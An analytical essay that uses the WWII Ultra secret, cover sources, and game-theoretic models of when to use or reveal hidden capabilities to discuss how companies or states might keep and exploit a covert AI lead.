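# What the Ultra secret suggests about hidden AI advantages between great powers

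## What Ultra was and what counts as a hidden advantage

Ultra was the Allied codename in the Second World War for intelligence from breaking the more important enemy ciphers. Much of it came from German radio messages encrypted on the Enigma, a portable cipher machine that the German armed forces adopted in the 1920s and trusted until their surrender. Germany never established that its enemies were reading these messages. The British government kept Ultra secret for almost three decades after the war, and people now use the name for the secret as much as for the intelligence.

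Ultra is relevant to artificial intelligence because a company or government might build AI systems well ahead of its rivals' and keep quiet about it. There is little direct evidence about whether such a lead could stay hidden, or what would follow if it did, so a large, well-documented secret from an earlier technology is worth studying closely. How much we can learn from Ultra depends on exactly what the British had and what the Germans did not know.

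### Enigma and Bletchley Park

A cipher is a method for turning readable text into text that outsiders cannot read. A key is the setting of that method that sender and receiver share. The Enigma machine carried out the cipher, and its settings were the key. When an operator pressed a letter, current ran through a plugboard that swapped pairs of letters, then through three wired rotors to a reflecting plate, and back by another path to light a lamp under the substitute letter. *Solving the Enigma* (Wilcox 2024) describes how clerks followed a list of which rotors to insert each day, in what order, and which letters to connect. A receiver whose machine had the same settings typed in the scrambled letters and read off the original.

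The machine was the cipher and the day's settings were the key. The Germans had reason to trust the system, because an enemy who captured a machine still lacked the key. The most common wartime model also allowed about 10<sup>23</sup> different encryptions, according to the museum at Bletchley Park, the estate where the British codebreakers worked.

There was also more than one Enigma to break. Ratcliff's *Delusions of Intelligence* lists the branches of the armed forces, the police, the railways and the Nazi Party among the users, each with its own variations. Harry Hinsley served at Bletchley throughout the war and later became the official historian of British wartime intelligence. In a talk to Cambridge computer scientists, *The Influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (1993), he said that the Germans at one point used about fifty separate Enigma ciphers simultaneously, with keys that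 changed every midnight. He said the British were reading twenty to twenty-five of them most of the time.

Polish mathematicians had solved the machine in the 1930s and passed on their methods in the summer of 1939, and the British made their own first wartime break in January 1940. Regular reading began that spring, but for the next twelve months it covered only one key from the Norwegian campaign and two that the German air force used, according to Hinsley's lecture *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (1992). Coverage grew enormously from the summer of 1941 but was never complete, despite the legend that the British read everything. They could not read the U-boats' own cipher from February 1942, when the German navy gave the machine a fourth rotor, until December. Ratcliff cites a Bletchley report from November 1944, when the organisation was working at full capacity, in which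 the codebreakers counted 77 percent of air force traffic as broken but only 18 percent of army traffic.

Ultra also covered more than Enigma. Louis Tordella, a former deputy director of the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, complained that the two were being confused. In his review *The Ultra Secret by F.W. Winterbotham*, which the US government classified as secret, he defined Ultra as the label that Britain and the United States agreed on for decrypts from any high-level system they attacked. Messages between Berlin and its army commanders, including Hitler's, went through other, more complex machines, and Bletchley broke some of those as well.

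Bletchley Park's staff grew from about 120 in 1939 to about 7,000 at the beginning of 1944. By 1945 it had reached nearly 9,000, including outstations, and three-quarters were women, according to the Bletchley Park Trust's head of content in Newnham College's *Research uncovers secrets of Newnham women sent to codebreak at Bletchley Park*. Most of the staff knew only part of the operation.

Far fewer people received the intelligence. *Churchill and Intelligence* (Gilbert, 2010) recounts that Churchill, the prime minister, protested in October 1940 at the "vast congregation" of officials seeing it, and that within three weeks the government had fixed the number of recipients at thirty-one. Churchill's own copies came in locked boxes to which nobody in his private office had a key. More people gained access as the war spread. Churchill personally briefed General Eisenhower in June 1942, and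 in a 1943 agreement Britain and the United States undertook to exchange their results and pass them to field commanders through special channels. Within a headquarters, wartime regulations since declassified by the NSA still allowed only the commander, the chief of staff, their deputies, the senior intelligence and operations officers and a handful of others to read it.

Germany used Enigma until the last day of the war. East Germany kept using Enigma equipment, in a shrinking role, until 1955, according to Station HYPO's *The Last Days of the Enigma* (2025).

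The public learned of Ultra in 1974, from a memoir by F. W. Winterbotham, a Royal Air Force officer who had organised the delivery of decrypts to commanders. Campbell recalls in *An Update on the Interpretation of the Ultra Documentation* that the news surprised historians as well as ordinary readers. Gustave Bertrand, a French intelligence officer who had worked with the Poles, had published a book on the breaking of Enigma a year earlier, but Ultra had remained, for practical purposes, a secret. In *The Historical Impact of Revealing the Ultra Secret*, Deutsch judged that Bertrand had left Winterbotham little to reveal, and attributed the silence to British and American indifference to anything in a foreign language.

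### Four things to hide

A hidden capability advantage is something one side can do that its rival cannot, where the rival does not know this or badly underestimates it. A side need not be ahead in everything to have one, and two enemies can each hold such an advantage over the other at the same time, while each believes its own messages are safe. Germany had hidden advantages of its own. Its codebreakers read a British naval cipher that carried convoy traffic until the end of 1942, and in the first half of that year they read the cipher of the American military attaché in Cairo, just when Rommel's army in North Africa was at its most dangerous.

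A state can also have a capability before it is able to use it. Bletchley produced many decrypts during the campaigns in Norway and France in 1940, but Hinsley held that the British could put them to no practical use because they lacked secure procedures for getting them to the front and people with the expertise to handle them. Gilbert credits the decrypts with helping to guide the evacuation from Dunkirk, but Hinsley deserves more weight because he knew the official records better than anyone. If he is right, Britain had the capability for about a year before it gained much advantage from it.

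The clause about underestimating fits Ultra best. The designers of the German systems assumed that an enemy would capture machines and keys in wartime and read some traffic for a while, on one key or another. They ruled out regular, daily reading across many keys, and without Bletchley's machinery they would have been right. A German signals officer in 1942 could have honestly admitted that the British might read an Enigma message now and then, and still have underestimated how much they were reading. Heinz Bonatz, a former head of the German navy's codebreaking service, was still making that mistake in 1970. Ratcliff quotes from a history he published that year, in which he conceded that the Allies had taken machines from U-boats but insisted that they could not have read the ciphers regularly.

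The word "secret" is therefore too broad. A government or company can hide that a capability exists, how strong it is, how it works, or that someone is using it against a particular target. In practice, some of these can be known while others stay hidden, as the following cases show.

| Case | Existence | Strength | Method | Use against a given target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra during the war | Germans allowed for occasional reading | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
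| Atomic bomb before July 1945 | Hidden from Germany and Japan, known to Soviet intelligence | Uncertain even to its makers | Partly known to Soviet intelligence | Hidden |
| Stealth aircraft after its unveiling | Public | Mostly hidden | Public in outline | Hidden until it strikes |
| Unreleased AI model | Often guessed | Hidden, and partly unknown to its makers | Public in outline | Hidden |

The entries for the bomb show why anyone who calls a lead "hidden" needs to specify whom it is hidden from. American officials hid the project from their enemies but failed to hide it from their Soviet ally, whose spies were inside it. A few years earlier, Poland had successfully hidden its work on Enigma from an ally. France had been supplying Poland with stolen German documents under a formal agreement, but the Poles did not tell the French that they had broken the machine until July 1939.

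The bomb also shows that the owner of a hidden advantage may not know how large it is. Nobody at Los Alamos knew how large the explosion would be until the test of 16 July 1945. Similarly, a frontier AI developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models of its time, learns what a new model can do by testing it, sometimes over months. Outsiders can reasonably assume that the company has a newer model than the ones it sells, but they cannot tell how much better it is, and for a while the company may not fully know either.

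A stealth aircraft is almost the opposite of Ultra. The US Air Force flew the F-117 in secret for years before acknowledging it in 1988, and anyone can now read roughly why its shape and coating make it hard to see on radar. The owner still protects the exact distance at which a given radar will detect the aircraft, as well as its current location, and that is enough to keep it useful.

Rivals can also learn how strong a capability is without learning how it works. Tordella thought Winterbotham's book badly wrong in its details, and noted with some relief that its author knew nothing of the technical side. But the book gave foreign governments an accurate baseline for estimating how good British and American codebreakers were, and they could extrapolate from the 1940s to what the same agencies might do with modern computers. Tordella feared that some of them would re-examine their own ciphers.

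A secret capability's existence is hard to hide once an enemy detects its use. If a commander acts in a way that makes sense only for someone who has read a particular message, the enemy learns that the message was read and that its messages are readable. Knowing that a capability exists, however, doesn't reveal when it is being used. A rival may know that stealth aircraft exist and have no idea whether one is overhead.

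Hidden advantages also differ in how much the owner loses when a rival discovers them. If the Germans had received solid confirmation that others were reading Enigma, they could have made it safe by steps that Hinsley called "not easy but not impossible", without knowing how the British did it. Japan would have had no comparable remedy if it had received confirmation that the Americans were building an atomic bomb.

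### Knowing more and doing more

Ultra gave the British an advantage in knowledge. They knew about German plans, positions and shortages that the Germans believed were secret. By contrast, a side with an advantage in productive capacity can do more research, write more software, build more ships or work through more plans than its rival in the same time, even if it knows nothing about the rival.

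The Battle of the Atlantic shows how the two interact. In the second half of 1941 the British used decrypts to steer convoys around waiting U-boats, and average monthly losses fell to about 120,000 tons, from 282,000 in the four months to June. Hinsley credits Ultra alone for the success of this rerouting, at a time when British anti-submarine defences were very weak. By March 1943 rerouting had stopped working, although the codebreakers were again reading the U-boats' messages, because Germany had too many boats at sea for convoys to avoid them. The Allies won that spring with stronger escorts, better radar and aircraft that could cover the middle of the ocean, and the decrypts made all of these more effective.

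Ultra was usually useful only when the Allies had the power to act on it. In early 1941 decrypts revealed the scale and timing of the German build-up against Greece, but Britain could not have spared a large enough force from the Middle East to stop it. David Kahn, a historian of codebreaking whom Deutsch quotes, concluded from the war as a whole that "ULTRA itself became useful when we had the power to exploit it." That slightly overstates the point, since Britain had hardly any power to exploit Ultra in the Atlantic in 1941 and still benefited greatly from it, because avoiding an enemy takes much less strength than beating one.

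An advantage in knowledge of this sort also ends differently from a lead in productive capacity. It depends on the rival's habits, so the rival can end it without knowing it exists. The German navy had not discovered that anyone was reading its messages when it added a fourth rotor, but the change still kept Bletchley from reading U-boat traffic for most of 1942. Germany could not have closed an American shipyard by changing its procedures. A rival who learns of a lead in productive capacity has to catch up, steal or attack.

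Ultra combined the two, because the knowledge depended on a large industrial operation. Tordella counted almost two hundred British bombes, the electromechanical machines that codebreakers used to find Enigma settings, by 1944, and more than a hundred machines of a more complicated design in the United States. Even then there was always more traffic than the people and machines could handle, so someone had to choose what to attack. The Germans didn't detect that their messages were being read, or discover the operation that made it possible.

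A covert lead in AI, meaning a hidden capability advantage held by a company or a state, would probably resemble the plant more than the decrypts. It would most naturally take the form of internal deployment, in which a developer uses a model inside the company for research, programming or planning, before releasing it or without ever releasing it. Some of the model's output would be knowledge in the Ultra sense. It might find zero-days, which are software flaws that attackers can use to break in and that are unknown to the people who could fix them. Or it might find a weakness in public-key encryption, which lets strangers communicate safely online without first sharing a secret key. Each person publishes one key for locking messages and keeps another for unlocking them, and the security depends on a mathematical problem that is supposed to be too hard to solve. A rival could remove those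 particular gains by patching the flaw or moving to different mathematics, much as the fourth rotor cut off access to the U-boat messages, but the developer would still have the model that found them.

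## Acting on a secret edge without exposing it

The British gained nothing from a decrypt until somebody acted on it, and any action gave the Germans a chance to work out that their ciphers had been broken. A commander who used a decrypt to sink a supply ship helped his own campaign, but if the sinking led the Germans to change their ciphers, commanders on every other front would lose that source of intelligence too. The Allies therefore did not leave the decision to whoever received the decrypt.

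The War Department's *Security Regulations for Special Intelligence* (1944), which American and British forces in the Pacific and Asia shared, required commanders to disguise any action based on Ultra. Under the regulations, "momentary tactical advantage is not sufficient ground for taking any risk" of exposing the source. Commanders could not attack a ship or position that Ultra had revealed until they had sent out reconnaissance or arranged some other disguise. Officers briefing pilots could pass on only details that might have come from another source, since the enemy might capture the pilots. Orders to units not cleared to receive Ultra could never contain the precise time, date or place of an enemy operation.

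### Cover sources

A cover source, such as a reconnaissance flight, is a plausible alternative explanation for knowledge that came from the secret source. The British relied on cover sources most heavily in the Mediterranean, where at two or three stages of the war they sank between 40 and 60 percent of the ships leaving for North Africa. According to Hinsley, they attacked a ship only after a British aircraft or submarine had sighted it and sent a report that the Germans and Italians would intercept. The British crew did not know they had been deliberately put in the ship's path.

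The cover worked by making the Germans and Italians overestimate Britain's ordinary forces, as the British intended. They assumed that Britain had 400 submarines and a huge reconnaissance force on Malta, when by Hinsley's account it had 25 submarines and three aircraft. The exact figures deserve some caution, because Hinsley was talking to a general audience and *The German Enigma Cipher Machine*, a letter to the journal *Cryptologia*, corrects another claim from the same talk.

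Hiding the secret was harder in the Atlantic, because there the British mostly used decrypts to avoid U-boats. Reconnaissance flights, which could explain how a ship was found, couldn't explain why convoys kept failing to appear. The Germans had a growing number of U-boats at sea, but their crews were seeing fewer convoys. So the British started a rumour that they had a radar that could detect even a submerged U-boat from hundreds of miles away. They spread it by telling their pilots to repeat it if the Germans interrogated them, and by letting captured U-boat men write home from prison camp. When the Germans held an inquiry, the cipher specialists insisted that Enigma was safe, and the inquiry concluded that radar was the explanation.

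*US and UK Policies and Practices in the Dissemination of COMINT*, a post-war review by the US Communications Intelligence Board, lists other wartime methods of hiding the source. Intelligence officers could attribute a decrypt's contents to a prisoner's interrogation or a secret agent, and they sometimes fabricated the agent's report. They could also look for the same information in a message sent in a weaker cipher and cite that message instead, which revealed much less. The British disguised Ultra from their Soviet ally in a similar way. They sent the Soviet General Staff regular summaries of decrypts about the Eastern Front, but claimed that high-ranking German officers were passing them the information through Switzerland.

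All of this took time and effort, and sometimes it failed. Teaching History with 100 Objects' *enigma cipher machine* notes that the intelligence went unused if nobody could supply a cover story in time.

### Coventry and Yamamoto

The most famous story about what was sacrificed to protect Ultra, that Churchill let Coventry burn, is probably false. German bombers destroyed much of the city's centre and killed more than 500 people on the night of 14 November 1940. In his 1974 memoir, Winterbotham wrote that Coventry's name had appeared in a decrypt at three o'clock that afternoon and that he had telephoned it to Downing Street at once. *Winston Churchill and the Bombing of Coventry* traces the belief that Churchill had advance warning to this claim. Other writers went further, claiming that he let the city burn so that the Germans would not suspect their ciphers had been broken.

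The records differ from Winterbotham's account. An official note, published by the National Archives as *“Moonlight Sonata” and Operation “Cold Water”*, shows that on 11 November a German prisoner told his room-mate about a colossal raid on Coventry and Birmingham, due between the 15th and the 20th. Another source supplied the raid's codename, Moonlight Sonata. By the next day, air intelligence expected a heavy attack at the full moon but was considering three possible target areas. The International Churchill Society adds that R. V. Jones, a scientist in air intelligence, received a decrypt early on 12 November that named Coventry, Wolverhampton and Birmingham. It did not mention Moonlight Sonata, and nobody connected the two. Jones, who received the same decrypts as Winterbotham at the same time, denied that any message had arrived at three o'clock. He remembered travelling home that evening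 wondering where the raid would be.

The story that Coventry was sacrificed to protect Enigma doesn't make much sense. Even if the British had been sure of the target, they could have moved guns and fighters there without exposing Enigma, because the talkative prisoner gave them a cover source. In fact they failed to work out the target, but they did not pretend to be unaware of the raid. At three in the morning on the 14th the Air Staff issued orders to jam the German radio beams, patrol over the bombers' airfields, bomb the beam transmitters near Cherbourg and concentrate night fighters and guns against the raiders. Ghostbombers, a website on the subject, concludes that the charge of sacrifice does not stand up to the evidence, and notes that the city's defences had been strengthened.

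The shooting down of Admiral Yamamoto is a better test because the Americans knew exactly what they were risking. Yamamoto commanded Japan's Combined Fleet and had planned the attack on Pearl Harbor. According to *Operation Vengeance* (Cox, 2018), American stations picked up a message on 14 April 1943 with the timetable of his flight four days later to Bougainville, in the Solomon Islands. Admiral Nimitz, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet, asked his intelligence officer whether Japan had anyone who could replace Yamamoto, and the officer thought not. Nimitz decided that killing Yamamoto was worth the risk, and told his subordinate to make "the operation appear fortuitous", according to HistoryNet.

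The interception of Yamamoto's flight was hard to pass off as luck. Eighteen fighters with specially delivered fuel tanks flew a roundabout course of some 600 miles to meet two bombers and their escort at a calculated minute. The cover story was that Australian coastwatchers hiding near Rabaul had reported the flight. The Americans also let Japan announce the death, which it did on 21 May. The pilots soon guessed the truth and talked, which angered the navy so much that their leader received a lower medal than it had first proposed. Despite this, American codebreakers went on reading Japanese naval messages. The story reached the newspapers only in September 1945, after Japan had surrendered, when the N.Z. Press Association's *YAMAMOTO'S END* reported that the Americans had solved the code.

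Nimitz risked his source and kept it, but that doesn't prove he judged the odds correctly. Whether a source survives doesn't show whether risking it was a good decision. To judge that, we would need to know how likely the Japanese were to change their code, and nobody at Pearl Harbor could have known that.

### Weapons an enemy can copy

The Allies feared that exposing Ultra would lead the Germans to change their ciphers, and that exposing some new weapons would lead them to build their own, which would be worse.

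The proximity fuze, a tiny radio set in the nose of a shell, made anti-aircraft guns far more deadly by setting off the charge when the shell came close to its target. American ships began using it in the Pacific in early 1943. The Allied chiefs allowed it only over water, where unexploded shells would sink, because the Germans might recover one on land and copy it. The Allies were especially vulnerable to a German copy because they had thousands of bombers over Germany. They relaxed the ban in the summer of 1944 for guns defending England against flying bombs, and gunners first used the fuze against German ground troops that December, when Germany had little time left to copy it.

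Window was much easier to copy. It consisted of strips of metal foil that bombers dropped to fill enemy radar screens with false echoes, and anyone who found a strip could see how it worked. British scientists had tested it by 1942, but the government held it back because German bombers might use it against British radar. German scientists had the same idea, and their leaders also held it back and even restricted research on it, for fear that the British would find out. For more than a year, neither side used it over Europe. The British finally dropped it over Hamburg on the night of 24 July 1943 and lost 12 of nearly 800 bombers, far fewer than usual. The Germans were using their own version against Britain within months.

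Britain had good reason to wait in 1942, since it wanted time to develop radar that could cope with the foil. But more bomber crews were lost with each month of delay, and Britain was waiting partly to protect an idea that it didn't realize the Germans already had. It would have been more useful to ask which side would gain more once both used the foil, and by 1943 Britain was sending far more bombers over Germany than Germany was sending over Britain.

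### How long to wait

These decisions share a structure that the political scientist Robert Axelrod set out in *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (1979), which covers broken codes, double agents and new weapons. He illustrated it with a dice game in which the player has to pay to keep waiting for a good roll. Waiting increases the player's average winnings only up to a point. On average, a player who accepts any roll wins $7, one who waits for a three or better wins $8.25, and one who holds out for a six loses $3.

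Axelrod and Iliev, in *Timing of cyber conflict* (2014), applied the same reasoning to the tools that states use to break into each other's computers. Their model divides time into periods, such as years, and has five ingredients:

- The stakes, *s*, are what the owner would gain by using the resource in the present period. The owner knows today's stakes, and knows how often high and low stakes occur, but not when the next high ones will come.
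- The threshold, *T*, is the lowest level of stakes at which the owner uses the resource. *G(T)* is the average gain on the occasions when the stakes reach it.
- Stealth, *S*, is the probability that the resource still works in the next period if the owner uses it now.
- Persistence, *P*, is the probability that it still works in the next period if the owner does not use it now.
- The discount factor, *w*, is how much a gain next period is worth compared with the same gain today.

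Let *V* be the value of holding a working resource. If the stakes reach the threshold, the owner collects *G(T)* and has a chance *S* of still holding the resource next period, so that the total is *G(T)* + *wSV*. If they don't, the owner collects nothing now and has a chance *P* of still holding it, which is worth *wPV*. Weighting the two by how often they happen gives

V = Pr(s ≥ T) × [G(T) + wSV] + [1 − Pr(s ≥ T)] × wPV

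Collecting the terms in *V* on one side and dividing gives

V = Pr(s ≥ T) × G(T) / [(1 − wP) + Pr(s ≥ T) × w(P − S)]

Suppose the stakes are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6. Let *w* be 0.9 and *P* be 0.8. The table compares a poorly hidden resource (stealth 0.4) with a well-hidden one (stealth 0.7).

| Use at stakes of at least | Share of periods | Average gain when used | Value if S = 0.4 | Value if S = 0.7 |
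|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6/6 | 3.5 | 5.47 | **9.46** |
| 2 | 5/6 | 4.0 | 5.75 | 9.39 |
| 3 | 4/6 | 4.5 | **5.77** | 8.82 |
| 4 | 3/6 | 5.0 | 5.43 | 7.69 |
| 5 | 2/6 | 5.5 | 4.58 | 5.91 |
| 6 | 1/6 | 6.0 | 2.94 | 3.39 |

The owner of the poorly hidden resource does best to wait for stakes of 3 or more. Stakes reach that level in two-thirds of periods and the average gain is then 4.5, so the average gain across all periods is 3. Dividing this by 0.52 (0.28 + 0.24) gives the resource a value of 5.77. With the better-hidden resource, the owner should use it every time, and the value rises to 9.46.

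Using the resource once lowers its chance of survival by *P* − *S*, so the expected loss is *w(P − S)V*. The owner should use it whenever today's stakes are higher than that. With a stealth of 0.4, the loss is about 2.1, so the owner should wait when the stakes are 1 or 2. With a stealth of 0.7, the loss is about 0.85, so the owner should use it even at the lowest stakes.

A reconnaissance flight sent as cover that raised stealth from 0.4 to 0.7 would add 64 percent to the value of the source. Even an owner who still used the source only when the stakes reached 3 could give up about a third of the gain from each use in exchange for that cover and be no worse off than without it. By this standard, the British flights over the Mediterranean seem well worth the effort, although nobody can say what the true probabilities were.

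Persistence has the opposite effect on timing, because an owner has more reason to save a resource that will probably still work later. Rare, very high stakes also make waiting worthwhile. If the six stakes are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the owner of the poorly hidden resource should wait for 8, and so use it in half of all periods instead of two-thirds. Axelrod and Iliev conclude that a country judging its weaknesses by the attacks it sees in quiet times may be badly wrong, because its rival may be saving its best attacks.

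Axelrod and Iliev's main example is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It made some machines speed up in short bursts while the control panel showed nothing unusual, and it escaped detection for 17 months. They judge that Stuxnet had good stealth and poor persistence, and that the stakes were high because a delay was worth much more before Iran could build a bomb than afterwards. All three were reasons to use it immediately, and the attackers apparently did.

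I don't find the part about persistence convincing. 

Axelrod and Iliev infer that Stuxnet had poor persistence, meaning a low chance of staying usable if held back, because it needed four zero-days and someone else might have found any of them. But they also cite evidence that outsiders independently rediscovered only 3 to 5 percent of the flaws in two popular browsers over three years. If Stuxnet's flaws were similar and independent of one another, there was a more than 80 percent chance that all four would stay unknown for three years. The case for using Stuxnet early then has to rest on its stealth and the stakes, which are probably enough.

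The worm eventually escaped from the plant and became public. Axelrod and Iliev identify two consequences that its makers may not have weighed properly. It broke a precedent against industrial sabotage by computer, and it alerted owners of power stations and factories elsewhere to the same danger.

### A rival who watches every move

In Axelrod's model a resource either survives or it doesn't. In 1960s work for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the game theorists Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler studied the subtler problem of how a player with secret information should behave when the opponent sees every move and can learn from it.

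Suppose only one of two warehouses holds anything valuable, and an intruder knows which. The guard thinks each is equally likely to be the valuable one, and can watch only one each night. The intruder scores 1 for entering the right warehouse while the guard is at the other, and 0 otherwise. The guard sees which warehouse the intruder enters, but doesn't learn the score until the game is over.

On the first night the intruder can go to the right warehouse and score ½ on average. But if the guard knows that the intruder is following the secret, that visit reveals which warehouse is right. The guard stands there from then on, and the intruder scores 0 every night. If the intruder instead ignores the secret and tosses a coin, the chance of picking the right warehouse is ½ and the chance that the guard is elsewhere is ½, so the score averages ¼ a night throughout the game. Over ten nights that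 comes to 2½, against ½ for using the secret at once. An intruder who knows which night is the last can do slightly better by tossing a coin for nine nights and using the secret on the tenth.

Aumann and Maschler's general result covers cases where revealing part of the secret helps the informed player. Let *p* be the probability the guard assigns to the first warehouse, and let *u(p)* be what the intruder can secure each night while ignoring the secret. In a long game, the intruder's best possible average is the height, at *p*, of the lowest concave curve that never falls below *u*. A concave curve never dips below a straight line between two of its points. Here *u(p)* is *p*(1 − *p*), which is already concave, so no hint to the guard can help the intruder. In games where *u* dips below such a line at *p*, the informed player gains by giving hints that shift the opponent's belief towards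 one end of the line or the other.

The guard in Aumann and Maschler's game knows that the intruder has the secret, while the Germans mostly believed that nobody could be reading Enigma regularly. The guard also sees the intruder's moves clearly, whereas the Allies used cover sources to obscure theirs. The Allies could therefore act on their information far more often than the intruder can, as long as the Germans kept looking for other explanations.

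### What the models leave out

Axelrod treated the stakes as independent of what the owner does, and he and Iliev set aside the possibility that the stakes depend on earlier events. In *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, Paulson and Griffin object that future stakes usually depend on current ones, and that the model doesn't explicitly include losses after discovery, such as the diplomatic damage when Germany learned that Chancellor Merkel's phone had been bugged. When they add losses and hold gains and losses steady or let them shrink over time, the choice becomes to act immediately or never. When they let gains drift at random, waiting can again be the better choice. Their numbers for Stuxnet are odd, because they set its stealth at 0.8 and its persistence at 0.2, which implies that using the worm made it more likely to survive.

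Good cover can protect a secret source, but it can't stop the enemy from reacting to the damage. In late 1941, the sinkings that Ultra made possible in the Mediterranean helped to drive Rommel back. They also led Germany to send more aircraft and U-boats to the area, and Hinsley judged that these neutralised Malta and cancelled out the value of the shipping decrypts for a time. The Germans were responding to the loss of ships and had not discovered the secret.

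A secret edge also probably gets harder to hide with each use, because suspicion accumulates. A German analyst might start by putting the odds that the British are reading Enigma at 1 to 1,000. If each lucky sighting of a convoy is only 10 percent more likely when they are reading it than when they aren't, one sighting barely changes the odds, but a hundred independent sightings raise them to about 14 to 1 in favour. An owner who judges each cover story separately will miss this accumulation. In *Spies in a barrel* (2025), a formal model of counterintelligence, foreign agents moderate their actions because the state learns from what they did before.

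Using a technology like Window or the proximity fuze also risks letting the enemy copy it. The harm the enemy could do with its own version may be larger than the loss of surprise, which can justify a very high threshold for using the technology. But using it adds less harm if the enemy is likely to invent it anyway.

Officials have their own reasons to wait too long. Everyone can see who was responsible when a source dries up after a commander uses it, but few people ever learn of a withheld warning that would have saved a convoy. In the example above, waiting too long loses much more than acting too often. Saving the well-hidden resource for stakes of 6 yields 3.39 instead of 9.46, whereas using the poorly hidden one every time yields only about 5 percent less than its best value. The imbalance mostly disappears when a few occasions matter far more than the rest. With stakes running from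 1 to 32, always using the poorly hidden resource yields 16.4 and waiting for 32 yields 15.7, against a best of 20.3. The case for hoarding a secret therefore depends heavily on whether the official is right that something much bigger is coming.

### Cover for a hidden AI system

A company or state with a covert lead in AI could hide its use much more easily than Bletchley Park could, because many of the best uses are internal. If a developer uses an unreleased model to improve its next one, or a ministry uses one to look for mistakes in its own war plans, a rival sees no outward sign comparable to a convoy changing course. Used in these ways, the system is hardly less likely to stay secret, so on Axelrod's reasoning the owner should use it constantly.

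Using a hidden AI system in ways outsiders could notice would require cover, and the wartime methods carry over fairly well. A company could credit a discovery to its human researchers or to a model it already sells, much as intelligence officers credited their information to a weaker cipher. An intelligence agency could attribute its knowledge of a software flaw to an informant. The owner could also release results at a rate that a large human staff might manage. A rival might then attribute the system's output to more engineers or a bigger budget, as the Germans and Italians attributed their losses to hundreds of British submarines that didn't exist.

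That sort of cover gets harder to maintain as the lead grows. A clever team can plausibly produce one surprising chip design, but sudden advances in medicine, mathematics and codebreaking from the same company within a year would seem stranger, even if each had a respectable explanation. And if the owner uses only results that people could have produced, it gives up much of the system's value.

Timing would probably still favour using the advantage. When Axelrod and Iliev assume that each use halves a resource's chance of survival, the best rule is to use it whatever the stakes if its persistence is 0.4 or less. A developer that expects competitors to match its system within a year is roughly in that position, because its lead will disappear even if nobody discovers it. A government has much more reason to wait if it expects its lead to last and fears a war in which that lead might be decisive.

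## Revealing a secret capability to gain leverage

A cover story lets a government use a capability while keeping it secret, but the government can't use it as leverage until a rival knows about it. Ultra didn't deter Germany, because German leaders didn't know it existed. A government that wants to use a capability to deter an attack or win a concession has to let the other side know what it can do, and the other side may then find a way to counter it.

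In the satirical film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union has built a Doomsday Machine that will destroy all life on earth if the United States attacks, but has told nobody, so the machine does not deter a rogue American general. Mahnken (2020) notes in *Selective Disclosure* that the real Soviet Union later fielded its own version of the Doomsday Machine, Perimetr, and did not disclose it for some time.

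A clandestine capability loses much of its effect once the opponent knows of it and can respond, unlike the Doomsday Machine, which would have worked just as well if everyone had known about it. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) gives the example of alleged American techniques for disabling North Korean missiles before launch. North Korean engineers could repair the weaknesses these techniques exploit if they knew what they were. Such a capability does not deter anyone if its owner keeps it secret. If the owner merely claims to have it, the rival will probably not believe the claim, but proving it may show the rival what to fix.

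### When revealing is worth the price

Earlier scholars mostly assumed that states would keep such capabilities hidden. Green and Long, in *Conceal or Reveal* (2020), argue that states sometimes do better to reveal them. This is more likely when the owner could replace the capability if it were lost, and when the rival may be unable to respond effectively.

Long explained the reasoning in *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities*, a 2021 interview for International Security's podcast. An owner with only one way of getting a warning or hitting a target risks a lot by exposing it, while an owner with several can lose one and still use the others. The time a rival needs to respond also matters, since it can fix some software flaws with a few lines of code but may need years to rebuild a fleet. Long would therefore reveal a capability that is replaceable and slow to counter,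 and keep one that is irreplaceable and easy to counter a closely guarded secret. He considered the case mixed for capabilities that are replaceable but easy to counter, or irreplaceable but slow to counter.

A rough calculation combines the conditions. Suppose a capability would be worth 10 to its owner in a war. The expected loss from revealing it is the chance that the rival counters it, multiplied by the difference between 10 and the value of the owner's next-best option.

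| | 90% chance that the rival counters it | 20% chance that the rival counters it |
|---|---|---|
| No substitute | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| Substitute worth 8 | 1.8 | 0.4 |

If revealing the capability would bring a political gain worth 3, the owner should reveal it whenever the owner has a substitute or the rival cannot easily respond. This makes revealing look better than Long suggested in the mixed cases, where only one of those conditions holds. But the calculation assumes that the substitute still works after the secret is out. A navy that learns that the enemy can hear its submarines will try to make them quieter, which would weaken every device that listens for them. A substitute is much less valuable if it depends on the same weakness.

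Green and Long give an example of each of the two extremes. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States had a programme in the early 1980s called CANOPY WING for interfering with Soviet command systems. The Americans did not reveal it, apparently because the Soviets could have repaired the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily. But after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet air defence conversations to show that Moscow was lying about what had happened. The release risked less because the United States had other sources of intelligence, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul of their communications.

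Ultra belongs with CANOPY WING. Britain had no substitute for it, and Germany could have secured its ciphers.

Long thinks revealing a capability is most useful in a long peacetime competition, where it can influence what the rival builds and the gains are easier to lock in. In a crisis, a state might reveal a capability to make its rival back down, but the rival can then repair its weaknesses and raise the same dispute again two years later. In a major war, he expects states simply to use what they have.

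Long may be too dismissive of buying time. In *Military Demonstration and Disclosure of New Weapons*, an article from the early nuclear age, Brodie considered a rival who plans an attack and relies on one special weapon to win quickly. Revealing a countermeasure might destroy the rival's confidence for only a few months, but Brodie thought the delay could be worth revealing the secret if it gave the defender a chance to avoid the war altogether. He admitted that such cases were unlikely.

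### Tracking Soviet submarines

Green and Long's main evidence is the American effort to find Soviet nuclear-missile submarines. In the 1960s the US Navy became very good at following them. Tracking the submarines gave the United States a warning of Soviet preparations for a major war that it could hardly get any other way, and officials feared that the Soviets would build quieter submarines if they found out. Both conditions favoured keeping the capability secret, and the Americans did so.

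John Walker, an American naval officer, and his accomplices revealed to Soviet intelligence that the United States could track Soviet submarines, which the public still did not know. The Soviets built missiles with a much longer range, which allowed their submarines to stay close to home under the protection of other forces. The United States took a while to work out what had happened, and years to recover some of its ability to track the submarines.

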